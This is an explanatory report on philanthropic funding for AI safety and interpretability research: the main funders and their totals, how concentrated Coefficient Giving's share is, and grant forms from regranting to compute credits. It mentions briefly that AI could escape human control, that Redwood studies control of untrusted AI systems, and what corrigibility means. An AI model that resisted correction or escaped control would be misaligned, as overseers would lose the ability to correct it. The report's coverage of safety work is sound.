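# Philanthropic funding for AI safety and interpretability research, shared research infrastructure and independent audits

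## What the money pays for and who gives it

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their builders did not intend. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do some of this work. University groups, nonprofit laboratories and government institutes do the rest. Most have no product to sell, so they depend on funders. The money pays for salaries, computing, software that many groups share, and audits, in which an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims.

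Interpretability is a branch of this research that studies a model's internal computations in order to explain, predict or change what it does. A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them gradually to improve the model's output, and afterward they stay fixed. When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to produce an answer. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input. Neither the weights nor the activations are labeled, so researchers look for patterns in the activations that match something a person can name, such as a language or a false statement. They then alter the pattern and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

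Researchers cannot do any of this through a chat window, which returns only text. A researcher outside the company needs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), software that records and edits activations, and enough hardware to run both. These needs are the argument for shared research infrastructure, meaning software, models, datasets and computing that many groups use and none owns for private gain. A single laboratory rarely has reason to build it for everyone else.

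### What makes funding public-interest funding

Funding is in the public interest, as the term is used here, when the giver intends it to benefit the public ahead of the giver or its shareholders. Company funding can therefore qualify, and not everything a charity spends does. Since nobody can observe the giver's intention directly, one has to infer it from the terms of the funding, mainly who may use the results and who profits if the work succeeds.

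Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from Manifund, a platform that itself channels grants. The awards can pay for researchers' hours and for the time of experts on Mercor's own platform, so some of the money may return to Mercor as business. Startups that compete with Mercor by selling training data cannot apply. Research whose findings anyone can read and use would still count as philanthropy, but spending on the giver's own product less clearly does. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This raises a similar doubt, because laboratories would receive computing rather than money they could spend on salaries.

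Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that by default it keeps no stake and donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Any gain then pays for malaria prevention, and Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants might affect. It would be hard to call that private benefit, so the investment counts as philanthropy. But the arrangement makes the accounts harder to interpret, because money that supports AI security work may be recorded as a gift for global health. The malaria charity reports that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

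Government programmes with corporate partners are harder to judge from outside. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million backed by philanthropies and by companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. According to Manifund, nobody has published how much each backer gives. France has a similar programme, Current AI, a foundation for AI "public goods". Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) lists Google and Salesforce among the partners in its initial endowment. Both programmes state a public purpose and meet the definition of philanthropic funding. How much influence the corporate partners buy is a separate question about researchers' independence from their funders.

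### How the money grew

For most of the field's history, the bulk of the philanthropic money came from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna. They launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 and worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to find neglected causes. That project became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and began funding AI safety in 2015, according to the news site Observer. Its early giving was uneven, and included a single $30 million grant in March 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

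The Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a second large source in 2022. It gave about $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August, and perhaps $32 million in all. The fund closed when FTX collapsed that November, and some grantees had to give money back. Open Philanthropy was again the dominant donor, with an estimated $46 million for AI safety in 2023.

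Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. The 2023 estimate of $46 million may cover different categories from the later figures, so the increase to $168 million in 2024 is only a rough guide to growth.

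Very large grants account for much of the recent rise. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Coefficient says it is moving quickly because it believes transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them.

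### The main funders, and how concentrated they are

The table is based on Manifund's edition of 1 November 2026. It combines grants made, grants recommended and plans, so the last column gives the basis for each figure.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B | Public grant lists; a post for 2026 |
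| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with its own funds | $60M | $200M | A staff member's post; a target since removed from its site |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for 2026, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | No figure | $100M | Job posting |
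| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Recommended grants; expected payout of the main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds for several donors, announced July 2026 | $0 | $45M | Expected size of first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | About $15M | $40M | Estimate; private communication |
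| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Announced programme; estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | About $0 | $11M | Running totals, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers | No figure | About $10M | €50M promised over three to seven years |
| Manifund | Platform for public proposals | $6M | $8M | Own data, extrapolated |
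| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Public database; its predecessor's remaining money |

The 2025 column adds up to roughly $566 million. Coefficient's $409 million is about 72% of that.

The main weakness of the 72% figure is that Coefficient's row combines two funds: $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund. The second fund covers global catastrophic risks (GCR), a category wider than AI. Without it, the share falls to 67%. The entries also change. In two weeks of September 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

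The Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no annual total, so its $15 million is an estimate. The fund made $1.75 million of grants through Manifund in 2025, and that money may be counted in both the fund's row and Manifund's. Removing the overlap hardly changes the percentage.

Missing funders affect Coefficient's share more. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The Future of Life Institute, which Manifund describes outside the table, listed $7.08 million in grants for 2025. Adding both sums in full and excluding Coefficient's broader fund still leaves Coefficient with about 63% of the total. Grants that Coefficient never published would raise that share. A fair estimate of its share among these philanthropic funders seems to be between three-fifths and three-quarters. That range is not a good estimate of its share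 of all AI safety spending, because the table excludes governments and AI companies' spending on their own research.

Expected funding for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, which would reduce Coefficient's share to 54%. But some of the money outside Coefficient comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient. He supplies $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the launch announcement for Lightcone Commons listed him as providing about $5 million of its first round.

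### Pledged, committed and paid

Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its public database lists $324.3 million for that year under the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund, about $27 million less.

The database is incomplete, which probably explains part of the gap. Manifund could not find the Resolution, Redwood or Tsimerman grants in it (the last is $10 million towards an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up). Those grants were announced in 2026, so they cannot explain a gap in 2025, but they show that large awards go unlisted for months. On 1 November the two funds together had $286.9 million listed for 2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. The categories may also differ, as some fieldbuilding could be listed under the GCR fund. Dates may differ too, because a funder can date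 a grant by when it was approved or when it was published.

Much of the confusion about funding totals comes from mixing up money that has been pledged, committed and paid. A pledge is a public promise of a sum, usually made before the funder has chosen the recipients. Money is committed once the funder approves a grant to a named recipient, often for several years, and paid when it reaches the recipient's account. Redwood's $70 million may count in full towards commitments in 2026, even though Redwood will receive it over two years. When a funder's multi-year grants grow quickly, as Coefficient's have, its commitments are well above its payments.

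Pledges are the least reliable of these. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money had materialised, and the pledge no longer appears on the foundation's website. In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of the company to a new public-benefit fund, and its seven founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). The fund would hold $100 billion if Anthropic reached a market value of $2 trillion. Anthropic had published no detailed plan for spending the money, and the announcement did not reserve any of it for safety research.

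### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that kept control of OpenAI when the company took its for-profit form in October 2025. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, making it the largest American charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost none of this was cash. The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and awarded about $41 million in grants during the year, none of which Manifund counts as AI safety funding.

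Its plans are much larger. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the board's chair, Taylor (2026), expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. This was to be an early part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. By late September the Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, relayed by Manifund. In early December the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the Foundation had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The Foundation has therefore met its target only if approved grants count before they are paid.

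Most of the programmes with published amounts have little to do with AI safety as defined above:

- Life sciences received a first $100 million in April 2026, for work on diseases such as Alzheimer's.
- Research on jobs and the economy received $250 million in May, by La Nación's account.
- The People-First AI Fund gives unrestricted money to American community groups. Its first $50 million went out as $40.5 million to 208 organisations and a further $9.5 million, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. A second $50 million, for 163 nonprofits, followed in October 2026, as announced in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).
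- A $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation, also from 2026, helps cities use AI in public services.

Safety research comes under the AI resilience programme. Its head, Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants across four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Under model safety, he wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely, and further alignment research. He didn't say how the money would be divided between the four areas. By 1 November the Foundation had published neither a list of these grants nor a way to apply for one. The $250 million in the table is therefore uncertain, and the part of it that reaches model safety could be much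 smaller.

### Two groups of donors

Nearly everyone in the table gives because of catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control or helps someone carry out a devastating attack. They fund alignment research, tests of dangerous abilities and training for new researchers, and some fund policy work. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also wants limits on the technology itself, including certified data centres, speed limits on development and off-switches.

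Another group of donors, active for about as long, focuses on rights, labour and public accountability. According to Observer, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman put $10 million in 2017 into the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which he set up with eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and several foundations to support research on bias and accountability.

Its largest current effort in the United States is Humanity AI, which ten foundations announced in October 2025 with $500 million over five years. The members include Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the members' five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. "Security" here includes the safety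 of driverless cars and automated credit decisions, whereas Coefficient groups security with technical AI safety in a portfolio focused on catastrophic risk.

Members give most of the $500 million directly through their own "aligned" grants, such as the $10 million described in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. A smaller pooled fund makes grants in the coalition's name. Its first awards, in May 2026, totalled $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, among them the AI Now Institute for policy research on accountability, TechEquity for holding the technology industry to account, and the Pulitzer Center for training journalists. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that brings communities together in libraries to discuss how AI should develop. The total in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity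 AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* also includes a $10 million open call, which had no recipients at the time.

The Current AI partnership's work is closer to shared infrastructure. Its backers promise open and accountable AI and wider access to locally relevant datasets in fields such as health care, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*. They began with $400 million and hope to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

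Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year across ten foundations, less than a third of what Coefficient says it committed in August 2026 alone. Both fund outside scrutiny of AI companies, though Humanity AI worries about discrimination and lost jobs and Coefficient about loss of control. They overlap little on interpretability, as none of Humanity AI's first pooled grants has the study of model internals as its stated purpose. Funders of interpretability include Schmidt Sciences, whose call for proposals in the field closed in May 2026, and the American research agencies DARPA and NSF, whose AI Forge programme offers university teams about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control and related problems.

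## Choosing the form of funding

The form of funding determines who picks the projects, how long applicants wait and how much work is left for the donor's own staff. Donors can easily underestimate the staff work. Manifund counts 119 people working on grants at Coefficient Giving, 43 of them on AI teams, and Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as the main limit on its impact.

### General support

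General support funds an organisation as a whole rather than one project. The funder investigates the organisation, agrees a sum that often covers two or three years, and lets its leaders decide how to spend it.

In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, then mainly a training organisation, $25.6 million in general support over three years. The following year BlueDot started making grants at scale, moved its headquarters to San Francisco and grew from 6 to 20 people within six months, according to Manifund. If Coefficient had tied the money to running courses, BlueDot would probably have had to renegotiate the grant. General support therefore suits organisations whose judgement the funder already trusts, especially when nobody can predict which project will be most useful in two years.

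Funders can make grants quickly. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after the first conversation. A donor with no contacts in the field will probably take longer, because most of the work is finding out whether a grantee's leaders are good.

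Large multi-year grants can lead to large mistakes that take a long time to notice. They can also leave an organisation dependent on one donor. Coefficient's $68 million grant to Epoch AI is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years, and few other donors in this field could take over a budget of that size.

### Project grants through a request for proposals

In a request for proposals (RFP), a funder publishes a list of topics it wants to fund and invites anyone eligible to apply. An RFP suits a funder that knows which questions matter but doesn't know who could answer them.

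The first round of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with a deadline of 10 September, according to the institute's *How to apply*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants then worked with the institute on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, as the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes. Roughly one applicant in 13 succeeded, and the institute announced the awards in February 2026, about five months after the deadline.

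The winners included economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A funder relying on its existing contacts in AI safety could easily have missed them.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the £27 million fund is backing some 60 projects, which would make the average grant £450,000. The true average is probably lower, because £27 million was the total available for the programme and the institute was already planning a second round.

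Applicants who get no funding do most of the work that goes into an RFP. If each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project spent ten hours on the form (an illustrative figure), they spent about 7,400 hours in total, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Many then start new applications elsewhere. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduces a public database of funding opportunities, describes applicants answering the same questions for five funders on slightly different forms. Grantmaking.ai's own $1 million round in 2026 drew 581 applications and funded 33 projects, at an average of $30,303 each.

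RFPs also fail when the funder is late or changes its mind. Schmidt Sciences closed calls on trustworthy AI and interpretability in May 2026 and promised decisions that summer. By 1 November it had announced no recipients, and researchers can't hire based on a pending application. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for an RFP on AI and forecasting on 7 February 2026. Less than three weeks later it announced it was winding down the fund behind the call. It kept reviewing the proposals but expected to support fewer than it had announced, according to its *Request for Proposals*.

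### Joint government and private programmes

Governments often run RFPs with private partners, who can supply things other than money. The Alignment Project offers recipients cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. The project's listing on the government's grants site names Amazon Web Services as the source of the computing. Private backers may also invest in projects with commercial potential.

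The project started with over £15 million and added £12 million when new partners joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the total, according to the AI Security Institute, though Manifund's survey omits this figure. When a private donor joins such a programme, civil servants select the projects and pay the grants, but the donor gives up most of the choice of projects.

AI Forge, the American programme run by DARPA and NSF, is narrower. NSF's *AI Forge* says the programme aims for breakthroughs in AI for national security. Its other sponsors include the Air Force and US Cyber Command. A contractor, Riverside Research, sends each call to universities that have joined the programme's forum. A university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle. The programme's governing council invites the best teams to a pitch day and chooses the winners, and Riverside then negotiates a contract with each winner's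 university. Work lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

AI Forge's eligibility rules exclude a large part of the field. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and national laboratories can't take part even as partners. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, published these rules in *About AI Forge*. The site also listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so there is no basis yet for judging the programme.

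The first cycle capped each budget at $1.5 million including overhead, the share a university takes for buildings and administration. An illustrative overhead rate of 60% of direct costs would leave about $940,000 for the research. An early summary, EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, gave an expected award range of $750,000 to $3 million or more, so a team relying on it could have designed a project twice as large as the programme would fund. One year is also short for a university that has to recruit. Such a programme works best for an existing team that can start as soon as the contract is signed.

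### Career grants and rapid grants

Some useful work costs less than the staff time needed to evaluate it properly, so funders that offer rapid grants check applications much more lightly. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, applying for up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days on average. Successful applicants claim a single lump sum. They need written approval before changing the plan materially, and they owe a short report within 60 days of finishing.

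By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,181 of these grants, worth $3.50 million in total, or about $3,000 each on average. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 early grants averaging about $650, which mostly paid for computing and model access for people testing models or repeating published experiments.

Career grants support people while they move into the field. BlueDot's range from $20,000 to $200,000, and it decides on applications in 12 days on average. By the same date it had awarded 95 grants, averaging about $59,000. Coefficient handed its own career programme to BlueDot in September 2026. That makes applying simpler, but anyone BlueDot turns down now has one fewer funder to ask.

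Losing $3,000 on a bad grant matters little, so the main risk with rapid grants is that the funder never learns which ones worked. Manifund found only 851 grants, worth $2.09 million, on BlueDot's public list when the headline total was 1,181, so outsiders can't assess the programme from its published record. People already connected with BlueDot or the field are more likely to receive a grant, and BlueDot can't send money to some countries, including China and India. Another weakness of career grants is that the recipient needs a job or another grant when the money runs out.

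### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives a chosen person a budget and lets that person make grants without committee approval. The regrantor usually works in the field and already knows people who need money. The Falcon Fund on Manifund's platform, for example, has $500,000 for grants mostly between $25,000 and $150,000, with decisions in about a week. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar but larger program, in which about 40 people each hold roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for "speculation grants" that reach applicants before the fund's slower main round.

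This arrangement suits urgent, early work that a committee would find hard to assess. It also saves the donor from reading applications, although somebody still has to check that each payment is legal and send the money.

The quality of regranting depends heavily on whom the donor picks as regrantors. They tend to hear about projects through friends and colleagues, so they may overlook good projects by strangers and favour people they like. Money granted quickly is also hard to get back. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation because of a researcher's public statements, but he had already received a speculation grant.

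Lightcone Commons has added a partial check on its invited "direct grantors", who can pay a project immediately. If the project wins money in the next joint round, the first part of that money repays the grantor's budget. A grantor whose projects rarely win money in these rounds should therefore run out of money sooner.

### Pooled funds

A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and its managers choose the grants. Donors have little to do after the initial checks. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with about one full-time member of staff. Grants from the Transformative AI Fund are typically between $10,000 and $150,000. It aims to answer applicants within six to eight weeks, but in November 2026 it warned them of longer waits.

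Some pools give donors more say. In Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. The platform charges 5% on top of the grants, 3% for Lightcone and 2% for the evaluators. Applications for its first round closed on 23 August 2026, and at least one applicant had heard the result by 1 November, ten weeks later.

Managers of a pool can leave, and money can stop coming in. Two recent endings show how differently this can happen.

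The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in August 2026. Since 2017, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, many of them to individuals and small new projects. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It held about $3.7 million when it closed, three times what it gave in 2025, so lack of money doesn't explain the closure.

One of the managers set out the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, while noting that colleagues might disagree:

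- Other funders now ran high-volume programmes for technical research, career changes and policy, which had been rare in 2017.
- The fund relied on part-time managers who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research. Small grants, however, benefit from full-time staff who can process applications, and in the manager's view full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep judgement about the field.
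- Several managers had other work that seemed more valuable. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.
- Grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects created legal work and risk for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The manager had begun to avoid some grants because of what the host could handle.

The last reason is the most useful to donors because they can check for it in advance. A fund may advertise grants to individuals and companies while its legal host finds those grants difficult to make. The manager called the host's choice reasonable and said the successor fund could still make such grants.

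About three-quarters of the remaining money went to existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest became a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone waived its fees because managers of the closing fund were also involved in the platform. A reader commented on the post that fees were the smaller problem, since in such a small field the managers would often be funding friends and former colleagues. The closure also left donors without an independent assessment. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can decided that it couldn't apply its review of the old fund to a successor with a new team and scope.

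The AI Safety Fund is ending more quietly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners set it up in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an independent administrator, ran it for the companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum. The first round of grants, in April 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached itself and paid only for research on deployed versions of leading models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

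Open calls followed in late 2024. In December 2025 the fund announced 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They received over $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. By then Meridian was closing and the Forum had taken over the fund, so the companies' own association now managed a programme that an outside body had run. The Forum reserves the remaining money for narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, according to its *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum hasn't announced a closure, but Manifund interprets the change as a winding down, which is reasonable given that the fund had named no new recipients in 2026 by November.

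The Long-Term Future Fund had money left but no managers who wanted to continue. The AI Safety Fund had lost its administrator and spent much of a fixed sum, with no published plan to replace the money. These problems are weak evidence about whether the funds chose good projects, but they suggest that a donor should ask who would take over if a fund's managers left and what would happen to unspent money.

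### Prizes

A prize pays for a result, so the funder takes little risk that the work will fail. In 2026 the Corrigibility Research Fund paid $75,000 in two rounds of prizes for work that already existed, and $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants. (Corrigibility means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.)

Retrospective prizes like these are quick to run because judges can read the finished work. They reward people whom no funder had noticed, but they provide no income while the work is under way. Prizes announced in advance have the same problem on a larger scale. Most of those who can compete have savings or an employer, and several teams may spend money pursuing a single award. Alongside its $5–20 million prize for inspections between AI laboratories, the Survival and Flourishing Fund will consider grants to prospective inspectors, which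 eases the problem.

### Seed funding and equity

Seed funding pays people to start an organisation. Coefficient launched Project Tailwind for this purpose in September 2026, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages:

| Stage | Amount | Intended use |
|---|---:|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2M | Developing an idea and building a team over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2M–$20M | Launching and expanding an organisation over 18–36 months |
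| Scale | $20M–$200M+ | Starting a large organisation with an exceptional team, or expanding a proven one |

Founders first send Coefficient Giving an expression of interest. Coefficient invites promising candidates to submit a proposal and then attend a short pitch meeting, and aims to decide and pay soon afterwards. Especially strong candidates can skip the proposal. Founders don't need a legal entity for pre-seed money. A team that makes good progress can ask for seed money within three months, but for that it needs its own legal entity or a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money for it. According to *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient is also recruiting talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals, so it evidently expects good founders to be harder to find than money.

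New safety organisations can fail for the same reasons as any other new organisation, and they also have more trouble telling whether their work is succeeding. A shop can learn from its sales whether customers want its products, but nobody can easily measure a catastrophe that didn't happen. Coefficient advises would-be founders to talk to existing organisations first, because some ideas would do better as a new team inside one of them.

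Equity funding gives the investor a claim on part of a company. The *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* offers startups mentoring and $100,000 through a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. The fund's money converts into shares at a company value of at most $10 million. If later investors value the company at $30 million, the $100,000 still buys about 1%, roughly three times what it would buy without this cap.

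Equity suits safety tools that customers will pay for, and any profit can fund further work. But a company can grow by selling something that has little effect on safety. Coefficient will consider public-benefit corporations (companies with a stated public purpose) but doesn't expect to fund other for-profit companies.

### Computing and API credits

Researchers often need computing as much as salaries, and companies that sell computing can donate it directly. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training existing models further (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, such as testing whether safeguards survive later training. Other firms give credits for an API, which lets programs send requests to a model.

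NVIDIA's pledge of $250 million in computing to British researchers is much larger. The computing will be worth $50 million a year and will come through British cloud companies that partner with NVIDIA. Most will go to the wider AI safety and security research community, and a smaller part will go to named groups, including laboratories led by Oxford and University College London.

The stated value of donated computing gives a recipient only a rough idea of scale, because the amount of computing it represents depends on the price used to calculate it. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour on one advanced chip costs $2.50. NVIDIA's $50 million a year would then pay for 20 million chip-hours, enough to keep about 2,300 chips running all year. If the donor valued each hour at $5, the same $50 million would cover half as many. The value to the recipient may also differ from the cost to the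 donor, since a company can donate capacity that it would otherwise have left idle.

Credits usually come with limits on where the recipient can spend them. Outside AI safety, RISC-V International describes research grants of up to $50,000 paid entirely in Google Cloud credits for Google's models, which cannot be exchanged for cash. Such a grant is almost as useful as money to a laboratory that would have bought the same computing anyway, but it may be worth very little to one that needs an engineer. An interpretability group should also check that the service lets it record a model's activations.

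A recipient of computing credits should ask which chips and models the credits cover, how many hours they buy, when they expire, and who pays for data storage and technical help. AI Forge sensibly asks teams to specify their computing needs separately and leave cloud costs out of the main budget. Reviewers can then see whether a project has enough staff to use the computing it requests.

### A donor with $10 million and two part-time staff

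Suppose a donor has $10 million and two employees who each work 15 hours a week on grants, or about 1,380 hours a year between them. The donor is considering one large grant, a regranting pool and a contribution to a pooled fund. The pooled fund's fee and ten-week wait are based on the first Lightcone Commons round, while the other delays and all the staff hours are illustrative.

| | One large grant | Regranting pool | Pooled fund |
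|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | $10M to one laboratory over three years | Five regrantors with $2M each, making 200 grants of $50,000 | $10M in one round, including a 5% fee |
| Staff hours | 150 to investigate, 120 for later reviews | 180 to choose regrantors and set rules, 600 to check and pay grants | 60 to assess the fund and its evaluators |
| First payment | After about 8 weeks | After about 7 weeks | After about 12 weeks |
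| Last award | The same time | After about 26 weeks | The same time |
| Donor's control | Chooses the laboratory, with little say afterwards | Chooses the regrantors and the rules | Chooses which evaluators to follow |

The pooled fund needs the least work, but its fee of about $480,000 leaves $9.52 million for grants. The regranting pool would take more than half of the staff's working year, mainly because someone must check every payment, though a platform could do those checks for a fee. Running an RFP as popular as the Alignment Project's would take even more time. At half an hour for each of 800 applications and six hours for each of 101 finalists, review alone would take about 1,000 hours, not including work on contracts.

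The large grant would take less staff time, but a laboratory able to spend $10 million well may already interest Coefficient or Longview. If either would have funded it anyway, the donor's gift mostly frees that funder's money for other uses. The gift makes more difference if the laboratory has a real gap in its budget, or if a second major donor would make it more independent. The two employees could ask the laboratory and its current funders about this before committing the money.

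Unless the donor knows one laboratory well, they would probably do better to put $8 million into a pooled fund and give $1 million each to two regrantors. Assuming the same hours per task, this takes about 300 staff hours: 60 for the pooled fund, 120 to choose the regrantors and set their rules, and 120 to check 40 grants. The donor can then compare the regrantors' choices with the pool's before deciding where to give the next $10 million.

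## Choosing between proposals

A funder can read only a few of its applications closely, so most selection procedures begin with a quick check of every application and reserve detailed review for the few that pass.

### From first contact to renewal

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) followed the usual order. It covered 21 research areas, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million within five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. It then asked the promising ones for their research plans, a budget, a timeline and a description of their organisation. For small grants, these documents and a short video call would probably be enough. For larger ones, the funder wanted to discuss its biggest doubts further.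 It aimed to decide within about two months of the application, and successful applicants had to pass legal checks before receiving any money.

An applicant whose project doesn't fit loses perhaps an hour writing 300 words, instead of a week writing a full proposal. But 300 words show little about method, so at this stage the funder mostly judges the topic and the applicant's record. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite topics and set a higher bar for three others. It also admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. A good proposal on an unfamiliar topic could therefore fail early for reasons unrelated to its quality.

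When a grantee running low on money applies for a renewal, the funder can compare what the team promised with what it did, and the decision is often about growth. Coefficient Giving says its renewals focus on expanding the best performers. It also says some grantees wait in a queue because nobody has time to investigate them, so a laboratory with a one-year grant should probably ask about renewal well before the year ends.

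The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, guarantees an application a place in a funding round only if it has first won one of the fund's speculation grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. That figure covers only applications that reached evaluation, so it does not show what share of applicants win one. A round then takes six to eight months.

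### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy became known for choosing causes by three criteria. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work already go into it, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring. With rough numbers, one can multiply them:

value of a grant = value of solving the whole problem × share solved by doubling the resources × grant as a share of current resources

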